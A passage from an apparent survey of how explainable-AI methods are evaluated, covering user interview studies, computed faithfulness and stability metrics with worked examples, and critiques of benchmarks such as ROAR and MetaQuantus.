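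The mixed studies covered nearly seven properties on average, compared with about five for qualitative studies and four for quantitative ones. The reviewers counted a property that came up in interviews the same way as one that researchers had measured with a question to every participant, so the higher average doesn't mean that the mixed studies measured each property well.

### Three objections

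The samples are too small to estimate how common something is. The 13 mushroom experts were unanimous about species, but even if they had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true share could be as low as 79% (at 95% confidence). Discovering that a problem exists takes far fewer people. If one user in five misreads a chart, a random sample of 13 users has about a 94% chance of including at least one who does.

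Small samples are also common in quantitative studies, where they are a bigger problem. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, which they consider too few for meaningful conclusions. They recommend a thorough qualitative study when researchers expect to find only a few users. This seems right, as long as the researchers don't present their findings as representative of the whole profession.

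Another objection is that researchers influence the answers they collect. Bobek and colleagues admit that teachers ran the sessions with students, who may have adjusted their answers because the teachers had authority over them. Röber and colleagues had one person conduct all 11 interviews. This made the interviews more comparable, but any bias of that interviewer would affect all of them. Röber and colleagues also note that people who agree to an interview about explainable AI may have unusually strong opinions on it.

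A second coder can't correct this influence, because it occurs before the coding. Giving more weight to participants' unprompted remarks helps. Publishing the anonymized transcripts and codebook, as Bobek and colleagues did, also helps, because a sceptic can then recode the transcripts.

Psychologists probably worry most that people have poor access to their own reasoning. A participant's account of why they trusted a prediction can be plausible without being faithful, just like an explanation of a model. Bobek and colleagues describe the thought as being filtered twice, first when the participant puts it into words and again when the researcher interprets those words. Speaking during the task rather than afterwards at least avoids relying on memory.

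How serious this is depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A doctor who says "I would trust the system more if I saw its variables" is predicting their own behaviour and may be wrong. But if a participant reads a chart aloud and gets it backwards, the researcher has observed a misreading, and that evidence doesn't depend on the participant's self-knowledge. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 17 of the 33 healthcare studies that evaluated understanding relied only on the weaker kind of evidence, users' reports of their own understanding.

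Whatever the technique, participants can judge only plausibility, so the clinician's doubt about simple scores is a reason to test their faithfulness.

### Combining words and numbers

Researchers can hold interviews first to find out what is worth measuring. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined decisions with an AI system, such as choosing a drug dosage. Participants thought aloud about a mock screen and described what they would do with it. The team catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions, ranging from calling a pharmacist to changing one's mind. A second person recoded 160 of the 737 quotes, and agreement (kappa) was about 0.84.

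A developer can use the catalogue to state in advance what an explanation is for. For example, a warning about a drug interaction should lead more doctors to call the pharmacist. A later experiment can count the calls, which is more informative than asking whether the warning was helpful.

Interviews can also follow an experiment, to help explain a score. Suppose users with explanations make no better decisions than users without them. They may have ignored the explanations, misread them or already known the information in them, and each possibility calls for a different change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses open answers to explain and occasionally qualify its quantitative results. A researcher who looks for a reason will usually find one, so a reason found after the experiment is a hypothesis that needs a new experiment to test it.

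In a third design, researchers collect both kinds of data at once and check one against the other. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had nurses and shift planners think aloud and wear eye-tracking glasses while they tried out a scheduling system. The participants also filled in questionnaires. The system showed forecasts of staffing needs with prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the actual value 95% of the time. It also recommended which shifts to change and gave a short reason for each change.

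Participants often misunderstood the intervals, and the uncertainty display reduced their confidence in their decisions. Without evidence of the misunderstanding, this loss of confidence could have been mistaken for sensible caution. Participants generally liked the reasons attached to the advice, but the reasons had no significant effect on their confidence or on whether they accepted the advice. Favourable comments alone would have made the reasons look more effective than the measurements suggest.

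*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies, 36 of which combined quantitative and qualitative methods. Of these 36, 22 added open questions to an experiment or a survey, and only five included interviews. A text box at the end of a questionnaire takes little effort to add and can reveal surprises, but it doesn't let researchers ask respondents what they meant.

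### Counting coded answers

Once researchers have coded their transcripts, they can count how many people mentioned each theme. Reporting these counts helps readers avoid giving a memorable quote too much weight, since a striking complaint may have come from one participant or from nine. Researchers can also use the counts to compare groups and to see which themes tend to occur together.

However, the number of people who mention something depends on who had the chance to. Röber and colleagues report figures such as 7 out of 10 and 3 out of 8 because the interviewer didn't ask every clinician every question. Silence also doesn't mean disagreement: about half of the clinicians raised the model's background unprompted, but perhaps all 11 would have called it important if the interviewer had asked.

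Comparisons between groups are even riskier. Bobek and colleagues compare how often codes occur among experts and students, but they created some codes only for the experts, so the absence of these codes from the students' results doesn't show that no student said anything similar. The students also had tasks that the experts didn't, and met the interviewer in person rather than online. With only 13 experts, one person changes a percentage by almost eight points. And since the coders worked together, it's hard to say how much the counts would differ if another team had coded the same transcripts.

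Counting also discards the context that interviews are meant to capture. If researchers only count how often the code "omission" occurs, an expert who couldn't read the chart counts the same as one who thought its data were useless. Researchers who publish counts should split a code when the reasons behind it differ, and print at least one quotation for each reason.

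## Metrics computed from the model and the explanation

Interviews and think-aloud sessions show how people interpret an explanation, but participants can't tell whether it is faithful to the model. A computed metric can test this against the model.

### From a property to a number

A program can't calculate "faithfulness" until someone has decided what the word means in practice. This usually takes four steps:

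1. State what the explanation claims, for instance that the output depends on a certain word.
2. Choose a comparison, such as the same text without the word.
3. Score the model's response, here by how far its output falls.
4. Average the results over several comparisons or several texts.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight published metrics in a common notation that expresses these choices. The faithfulness formulas below follow their versions. In this notation, s(x) is the model's score on an input x. For a classifier, the score can be the probability of the class it chose for the original input, and that class stays fixed when the input changes. If a model classifies a review as positive, s is the probability of "positive" for every edited version of the review, even one that the model would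 classify as negative.

Choosing the comparison probably takes the most judgement. A program can delete a word from a text, but a loan model needs a number for income, so the program has to replace the applicant's income with another number. Dembinsky and colleagues list many options from the literature, including zero, the average, random noise and a value from a similar case.

The choice of reference affects what the result means. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that replaces an applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor, whereas Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold. Suppose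 an applicant has more savings than someone who only just qualifies, but less than someone at the 75th percentile. Comparison with the 75th-percentile profile could make savings a reason for the rejection, although the applicant already has enough to qualify.

### Deleting words and keeping words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are metrics for rationales. If R is the set of words in the rationale, then:

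comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R only)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the program deletes the rationale, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the program keeps only the rationale, so a low value is good. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread because a low value means that the rationale suffices.

Here is an invented example. A sentiment model reads "great, not bad" and gives the following probabilities of "positive" to the whole text and its parts:

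| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| great, not bad | 0.9 |
| not bad | 0.8 |
| great | 0.7 |
| great not | 0.6 |
| great bad | 0.5 |
| not | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 |

One explanation method returns the rationale "not" and another returns "great".

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| great | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |

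"Not" does better on comprehensiveness, and "great" does better on sufficiency. Both calculations are correct, because the two metrics test different things. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on a word. It largely depends on "not", because removing that word leaves "great bad", and the model is then undecided. It hardly depends on "great", because "not bad" is positive too. Sufficiency tests whether a word is enough on its own. "Great" alone brings the output most of the way to 0.9, while "not" alone makes the model lean towards "negative".

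A rationale is only a set of words, so it doesn't show which of these statements is meant. Comprehensiveness is the metric for finding which word to edit to change the output, while sufficiency helps check a suspicion that the model decides on a single word and ignores the rest. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features for which comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a metric called infidelity each rank a different explanation first.

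A score of 0.4 is also hard to judge without a baseline. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing against naive or random explanations. In the example, a word picked at random has an average comprehensiveness of 0.27 (the mean of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3) and an average sufficiency of 0.53, so the rationale "not" is better than a random word on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on sufficiency.

A rationale's length also matters. A rationale that contains the whole text explains nothing, but its sufficiency is zero, the same as a perfect rationale's. A fair comparison therefore uses rationales of equal length. For methods that score every word, Jay DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced both metrics, took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results.

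Deleting words can also leave odd strings such as "great bad", which the model may never have seen in training. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing explanations of text classifiers, therefore uses "soft" versions of both metrics. These partly disturb the words at random, depending on each word's importance, instead of removing them.

### Predicting how much the output will change

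A feature attribution makes a more detailed claim than a rationale, because it gives each feature a number. *Infidelity* treats these numbers as predictions of how much the model's score will fall. If φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a change to the input, then:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ·I is the predicted fall in the model's score. When the change deletes one word, this is that word's attribution score. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. The formula squares the difference between the two, so low values are good. The metric tests the statement "if the input changes in this way, the score will fall by this much".

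Suppose an attribution for "great, not bad" gives 0.1 to "great", 0.4 to "not" and 0.3 to "bad". Deleting each word alone lowers the model's output by exactly these amounts, so the attribution's infidelity over single deletions is zero. Another attribution doubles the scores to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Its errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, so its infidelity is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.09.

*Faithfulness correlation* ignores this difference in scale. The program deletes or replaces random sets S of n features and calculates the correlation between the actual falls and the sums of the attribution scores:

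faithfulness correlation = corr over S of (s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φⱼ for j in S)

A higher correlation is better, and the maximum is 1. The correlation tests the claim that sets of features with higher total scores cause larger falls. With single words (n = 1), the original attribution and the doubled one both have a correlation of 1, so this metric is more suitable than infidelity for methods whose scores are not in units of probability.

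The number n is part of the claim too. If the program deletes two words at a time, the original attribution does badly:

| Words deleted | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| great, bad | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| great, not | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The correlation falls from 1 to −0.79, and infidelity rises from 0 to 0.13. The attribution is least accurate for "not bad", because the two words work as a phrase. Deleting either word lowers the model's score, but deleting both leaves "great", which is still positive. An attribution with one score per word can't represent this interaction. Three pairs are far too few for a reliable correlation, but the problem also occurs in longer texts, so researchers who report this metric should also report n.

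A related check adds up the attribution scores. Some methods are designed so that the sum equals the model's output for the input minus its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. A program can test this with two runs of the model. But an attribution can have the right total and still divide it wrongly among the features.

### Deletion curves

A *deletion curve* shows what happens when a program removes features one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the model's score should fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarizes the curve as the average fall over the first L steps:

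AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)], for k = 0 to L

High values are good. The metric tests whether the features near the top of this ranking are the ones the output depends on most.

In the invented example, deleting words in the order "not, great, bad" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The falls from the original score are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and their mean, the AOPC over two steps, is 0.4. The order "great, not, bad" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.1, for an AOPC of 0.3. Both orders leave only "bad" after two deletions, so the difference in AOPC comes entirely from the first deletion.

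The attribution from the previous example, which has a perfect infidelity score over single deletions, implies the ranking "not, bad, great". Its AOPC is only 0.2, because the model's score recovers to 0.7 once both "not" and "bad" are removed. The attribution correctly gives the effect of deleting each word alone, but its ranking is a poor order for removing the words one after another.

Single pixels in an image are too small to matter much, so the main experiments in the paper that introduced AOPC divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced them with random values in order of importance. Other researchers report the area *under* the curve instead of the area over it, so low values are good rather than high ones. A reader who confuses the two will rank the methods backwards.

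The program can also remove the *least* important features first. This tests whether the explanation has left out anything the model needs, and the score should stay high for as long as possible. *Insertion* is a similar test that starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, to check whether they are enough to bring the output back.

Another pair of metrics adds random noise to features instead of removing them:

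prediction gap on important features = average |s(x) − s(x with noise in the top k features)|

prediction gap on unimportant features = average |s(x) − s(x with noise in all other features)|

The gap should be large for important features and small for the rest. The vertical bars mean that a rise in the score counts as much as a fall. These metrics test whether the top features *influence* the output, whereas AOPC tests whether they *support* it. In "great, not bad", the word "bad" could have a large influence even if it lowers the model's score for a positive review.

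### Stability, size and known answers

Metrics for *stability* test the statement "similar inputs get similar explanations". A program makes small random changes to the input, produces an explanation for each changed version x′ and measures its distance from the original explanation:

average sensitivity = average over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

*Maximum sensitivity* takes the largest distance instead of the average. Low values are good for both. Some versions divide by the size of the change to the input, so that an explanation may change more when the input changes more.

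An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect stability score, so stability is not evidence of faithfulness. A small change in the input can also flip the model's output, for example when an applicant's income drops just below a threshold. A faithful explanation may then need to change a lot, which lowers its score. Several versions of the metric therefore compare only inputs that get the same prediction.

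Metrics for *size* test the statement "this explanation relies on few features". The simplest one counts the features with a score above some threshold. A version without a threshold uses entropy, which measures how evenly the attribution is spread:

complexity = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is feature j's share of the total attribution, ignoring minus signs. Complexity is 0 if one feature has all the attribution, and highest if all shares are equal, when it equals the natural logarithm of the number of features. The scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 have shares of 12.5%, 50% and 37.5%, so their complexity is 0.97 out of a possible 1.10. Dhaini and colleagues also use the Gini index, which measures inequality and so rises as the attribution becomes more concentrated.

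A researcher can also compare an explanation with a *known answer*. With real data nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers create synthetic data in which they decide what determines the label. In one dataset that Dembinsky and colleagues describe, the inputs are graphs (networks of points and lines), and the label depends on patterns such as a house shape. If G is the set of features that determine the label and R is the set in the explanation, then:

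precision = size of (R and G) / size of R

recall = size of (R and G) / size of G

intersection over union = size of (R and G) / size of (R or G)

Suppose the house has five points and the explanation marks five points, four of them in the house. Precision and recall are both 4/5 = 0.8, and intersection over union is 4/6 = 0.67. All three test the statement "the explanation marks the features that determine the correct label".

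This statement describes the data, and it applies to the model only if the model uses the same features. For instance, if graphs with a house also tend to have more points, the model might count points, and a faithful explanation of that model would get a low score. Dembinsky and colleagues note that synthetic datasets sometimes allow more than one valid way to determine the label. They relay a recommendation to include only inputs the model classifies correctly and with enough confidence. This helps, but a model that counts points can also be confident.

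A safer option is to use a model whose workings are known, such as a linear regression or a small network with weights set by hand. The explanation can then be checked against how the model itself works. However, a method that explains a linear regression perfectly may still fail on a large neural network.

### What the metrics cover

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues covers 362 publications, each of which introduced a new metric or a variant of one. It condenses more than 400 metrics into 41 groups, since many differed only in settings or small details. A group can fall under more than one property.

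| Property | Groups | What the metrics test |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | 18, and 3 in part | Does the explanation match the model's behaviour? |
| Plausibility | 12 | Does it match what people expect? |
| Continuity (stability) | 6 | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Parsimony (size) | 5 | Is it short? |
| Consistency | 2, and 1 in part | Do repeated runs give the same explanation? |
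| Coverage | 2 | Does every input get an explanation? |
| Efficiency | 1 | How long does the calculation take? |

Faithfulness has the most metrics, partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Having few metrics doesn't necessarily mean a property is poorly covered. One is enough for efficiency, for example, because a clock measures it well.

The sources are spread unevenly across the groups. Comparison with a known answer has 119 sources, deletion and insertion guided by the explanation has 75, and size has 51, but half of the groups have five or fewer. Of the 119, 50 use synthetic data and 69 use human annotations, such as the words a reader marked as the reason for a movie review's rating. Comparisons with human annotations usually measure plausibility, so the most common type of computed metric tests plausibility more often than faithfulness.

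Coverage also depends on the type of explanation. 25 of the 41 groups apply to feature attributions. For explanations in ordinary language, the review found published examples in only two groups, but it suggests that researchers could adapt 15 more.

Dembinsky and colleagues left out four metrics as conceptually flawed or unrelated to any of the seven properties. One gave saliency maps higher scores for correlating with the original image, so a plain edge map could do well. Another measured how useful an explanation was for a different task, which mixes the quality of the explanation with that of the model. A third counted how many different features counterfactual explanations changed across a dataset, with no clear reason why more or fewer would be better. The fourth gave counterfactual explanations higher scores for changing unrelated features, which could easily produce unrealistic cases,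 such as a person whose age changes but whose years of work experience don't.

Some metrics evaluate a method rather than a particular explanation. In *remove and retrain*, for instance, researchers delete the method's highest-ranked features from every training example, train a new model and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. This avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but the result is about the new model. Eight of the 41 groups, including weight randomization, need an altered model, special data or a specially built model. These metrics can help a researcher choose a method, but a bank can't use them to check whether the explanation it is about to send to an applicant is faithful.

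### Three methods on 32 datasets

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied five metrics to three methods that explain individual predictions. LIME and Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) fit a linear model to the original model's outputs on altered inputs. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average value and records how much the output changes.

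The team used 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on each dataset (the last two combine many decision trees). They selected up to five cases per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three misclassified. They grouped the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, in steps of five percentage points from 50% to 100%.

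The table shows the lowest and highest group averages for four of the metrics. Pereira and colleagues reversed the sign of the faithfulness estimate so that lower values would be better on every metric. The table uses the usual sign, so higher faithfulness estimates are better.

| Metric | Good value | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | High | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
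| Selectivity | Low | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Low | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.21 to 3.14 | 0.52 to 12.80 |

Feature ablation gets by far the best faithfulness estimate, but the method and the metric do almost the same calculation. Both change features and measure the effects, which the metric then correlates with the attribution scores. Pereira and colleagues point out this overlap themselves. The invented example had the same problem, since an attribution copied from single-word deletions had an infidelity of zero over single-word deletions.

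They consider selectivity, which is based on a deletion curve, a fairer way to compare feature ablation with LIME and Kernel SHAP. The three methods score almost the same on this metric. In the group with F1 scores of 70% to 75%, for instance, correctly classified cases averaged 0.488 for feature ablation, 0.495 for LIME and 0.500 for Kernel SHAP. Recommending feature ablation because of its 0.99 would be a mistake.

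Pereira and colleagues describe LIME as generally the most stable method. This holds for maximum sensitivity, where LIME had the lowest average in every group. On average sensitivity, feature ablation did better than LIME in half of the groups. But feature ablation had rare, extreme failures that average sensitivity alone would not show, and its maximum sensitivity reached 72.6 in one group.

The fifth metric, complexity, averaged 4.97 for LIME, 5.22 for Kernel SHAP and 2.57 for feature ablation on incorrectly classified cases in the group with the highest F1 scores. Attributions spread equally over about 144, 185 and 13 features, respectively, would have the same complexities. No reader could make sense of 144 features, but the maximum possible complexity also rises with the number of features in the dataset. Complexity and the number of features had a correlation of 0.71, so differences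 in complexity between datasets may reflect their number of features more than the explanations.

Pereira and colleagues also asked whether explanations are worse when the model is wrong. LIME's faithfulness estimate was lower for misclassified cases in eight of the ten groups, but Kernel SHAP's was lower in only six, which could easily be chance. They conclude that the complexity of the dataset matters more than the model's predictive performance. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since most of the correlations with the number of features were weak to moderate, and each group of F1 scores contains different datasets.

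### Why researchers use computed metrics

The comparison covered 32 datasets, three models, three methods and five metrics, and ran on one computer with a 14-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. It would have been very hard to do with people. Working at this scale also lets researchers look for rare failures. A study with thirty participants and ten explanations each would probably have missed the case with a sensitivity of 72.6.

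Computed metrics are also repeatable. A second team with the same model, data, code and settings should get the same number, whereas a second round of interviews would probably produce somewhat different answers. Repeatability depends on how completely the researchers report their settings, because LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples and the sensitivity metrics add random changes. In the group with the highest F1 scores, LIME's average sensitivity for correctly classified cases was 0.374, but its maximum sensitivity was 0.344. A maximum can't be smaller than an average taken over the same changes, so the two metrics presumably used different random draws. To reproduce either number, a reader would need to know which draws it was based on.

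Probably the greatest advantage of metrics such as comprehensiveness is that they don't depend on what people expect to see, so an implausible explanation such as "Posting" can still score well. Dhaini and colleagues, for example, compared eight methods on a dataset of 2,000 movie reviews in which people had marked the phrases that justified each rating. SHAP agreed best with these phrases. DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a baseline input, had the best faithfulness scores overall, and integrated gradients gave the most concentrated explanations. A researcher who judged the methods by their agreement with people would have chosen SHAP, even though DeepLIFT appeared to describe the model more accurately.

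## Tests of the metrics themselves

DeepLIFT's high faithfulness scores on the movie reviews are meaningful only if the metrics measure faithfulness. Researchers can't check this by comparing the scores with each explanation's true faithfulness, because nobody knows it. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of intelligence or anxiety, and XAI researchers have borrowed two of their concepts.

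*Reliability* is the consistency of a measure's results. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the property it is named after. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a program that counts the dark pixels in a photograph returns the same number every time, but that number is not a valid measure of faithfulness, because the program never uses the model.

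Researchers can also look for *convergent evidence*. If two metrics measure the same property, they should mostly give high scores to the same explanations. Agreement isn't proof that they measure it, since two metrics can share a fault. If they disagree, one of them may be faulty, or they may correctly measure different properties that are both called "faithfulness".

### Inputs the model has never seen

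Deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with 90% of its pixels painted over. A network may fail on such an image no matter which pixels were covered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a network's loss of accuracy after pixels are deleted comes from the images being unfamiliar. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and much of the original network's failure came from the unfamiliarity of the images. A deletion metric would have wrongly counted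 the randomly chosen pixels as vital.

Their remedy is the remove-and-retrain procedure, known as ROAR:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each damaged training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the test images with the same damage. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method.

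Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good order, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both add noise to the image 15 times, compute a map each time and combine the results. The test took 2,700 training runs, with five networks trained on each of 540 damaged datasets.

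### A score for a different model

The usual objection to ROAR is that the explanations describe the original network, while accuracy is measured on a new one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carry the same information.

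ROAR can give a faithful map a bad score when images contain duplicate information. For example, a set of X-rays might have the same hospital code in two corners, and a network might use only the left one. A faithful map would highlight the left corner. When ROAR deletes that corner and trains a new network, the new network learns to use the right corner, so accuracy stays high and the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of deletion, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy is gone. That would reveal the duplication, but not which copy the original network used.

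A drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, where the label depends only on pixel 1. Depending on the model, the map ranks pixel 1 first half of the time and pixel 2 first the other half. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks pixel 1 first, the new map contains no information about the model, yet its ROAR score is better because ROAR now always deletes the pixel that determines the label.

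The 2026 workshop version of the paper tested the same idea on real photographs by blurring the maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Blurred and original maps were compared in 81 combinations of dataset, map type and deletion level. An ordinary (Gaussian) blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them, and a filter that spreads the brightest values improved it in 74, though some of the differences were small. ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to remove confounding effects, was no more resistant to blurring, as the two filters improved its average score in 78 and 76 of the combinations.

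Song and colleagues trace this to the shape of the deleted area. On bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neither deletion depends on the model, but a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head, while the bird is still easy to recognize through scattered gaps.

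This may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. For a method with compact maps, random rectangles would be a fairer baseline than scattered random pixels, which are easy to beat.

### Psychological tests for saliency metrics

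ROAR gives one score per explanation method, so it can't show whether a particular saliency map is faithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) therefore examines metrics that can score single maps instead.

They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. For each of the 10,000 test images, they made four maps, using sensitivity (the size of the gradient), gradient × input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces the output back through the network's layers. As a baseline, they made a fifth map with an edge detector, which ignores the network.

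They scored the maps with faithfulness correlation for single pixels and with AOPC, the average drop in the model's output as pixels are deleted. They deleted pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and replaced each deleted pixel with either the average colour or a random colour.

Tomsett and colleagues treated each explanation method as a psychological test and each image as a rater. If a metric is reliable, the images should agree on which methods are best. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

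α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like Cohen's kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Question | Statistic | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Do different images rank the methods in the same order? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Do images with high scores for one method have high scores for the others? | Mean rank correlation | 0.13 to 0.67 |
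| Do faithfulness correlation and AOPC (most important first) agree on maps from one method? | Rank correlation | 0.00 to 0.34 |

The average scores were very precise because each came from 10,000 images. But alpha was at most 0.48, so the averages predict poorly which method will do best on a new image.

The ranking of methods also depended on the replacement value. When the most important pixels were deleted first, gradient × input scored best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. Tomsett and colleagues point out that painting all the pixels along an edge in the average colour changes the edge's contrast without removing it. Random colours destroy the edge more thoroughly, so methods that highlight edges score better with them.

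Deleting the least important pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition now ranked highest, and gradient × input ranked lowest. Both leading methods give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and deleting these areas has little effect on the network. Gradient × input and SHAP did poorly because they give some pixels negative scores, and the program deleted those pixels first.

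The positive correlations between scores in the two deletion orders may be a sign that the orders disagree about which maps are good. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, with the highest for SHAP, but high scores are good in one order and bad in the other. If the correlations use the raw scores, as the formula in the paper suggests, SHAP maps that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. A likely reason is that the classifier easily changes its answer on some images whatever the program deletes, so both scores partly measure how fragile the image is.

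The comparison with raters has a weakness, because human raters in a reliability study all judge the same thing, while each image has its own set of maps. SHAP might be more faithful on frogs and gradient × input on trucks, and then even a perfect metric would have a low alpha. Tomsett and colleagues call the analogy imperfect and present their results for one network and one dataset as a demonstration that these metrics *can* be unreliable.

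Later work used more varied settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six network architectures and four datasets, with both deletion orders, and also found that different settings can produce different rankings. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) addressed the inconsistency with a benchmark that applies one set of faithfulness metrics to images and texts across several types of network. The image part uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs, according to the paper's poster. With a shared benchmark, two teams no longer get different rankings just because they chose different data or settings. But the benchmark can't show that its metrics are valid. If a metric favours maps with compact shapes, every team will get the same biased result.

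### No true explanation to check against

Tomsett and colleagues tried to get true explanations from generated images, but succeeded only with very simple networks, and the results did not carry over to the more complex network and photographs. Researchers have kept trying. *XAI-Units* (2025), for instance, benchmarks explanation methods with unit tests, which are small checks with a known correct result.

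Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that without true explanations researchers can't establish a metric's validity, but they can still test its reliability. Their software, MetaQuantus, changes the input or the model and records how a metric's scores respond. It tests for two qualities:

- *Noise resilience*: after a tiny change that leaves the predicted class the same, the metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay the same.
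- *Adversary reactivity*: after a drastic change that alters the predicted class, the scores should change, and for the worse.

For images, a tiny change adds a random number between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, while a drastic change adds a random number as large as 1. The software also multiplies the network's weights by random numbers, which are very close to 1 for a tiny change and spread widely around 1 for a drastic one. Each of the two qualities gets two marks from 0 to 1, one for the distribution of scores and one for their order. The average of the four marks is the *meta-consistency* score.

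Hedström and colleagues tested two metrics for each of five properties. The table shows the average meta-consistency on ImageNet.

| Property | Better metric | Other metric |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel-flipping, a deletion curve: 0.698 | Faithfulness correlation: 0.480 |
| Response to randomization | Weight randomization: 0.697 | Random logit (explains a different class): 0.604 |
| Size | Sparseness: 0.636 | Complexity: 0.562 |
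| Stability | Local Lipschitz estimate: 0.615 | Maximum sensitivity: 0.610 |
| Overlap with the marked object | Relevance mass accuracy: 0.580 | Pointing game: 0.537 |

One of the averaged marks is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after a tiny change. The ImageNet experiment compared three methods, so random shuffling would keep a third of the ranks on average. Faithfulness correlation did no better, keeping 34% after tiny changes to the image and 33% after tiny changes to the network. Pixel-flipping kept 71% and 72%. Some of faithfulness correlation's instability may come from its random sets of features rather than from the tiny changes, and averaging over more sets might reduce it.

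The overall score is harder to interpret. MetaQuantus bases the mark on the distribution of scores on the average p-value of a statistical test comparing scores before and after a tiny change. If the change has no systematic effect, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A perfectly resilient metric with a little random variation would therefore get 0.5 on this mark, and its meta-consistency could not be much above 0.875.

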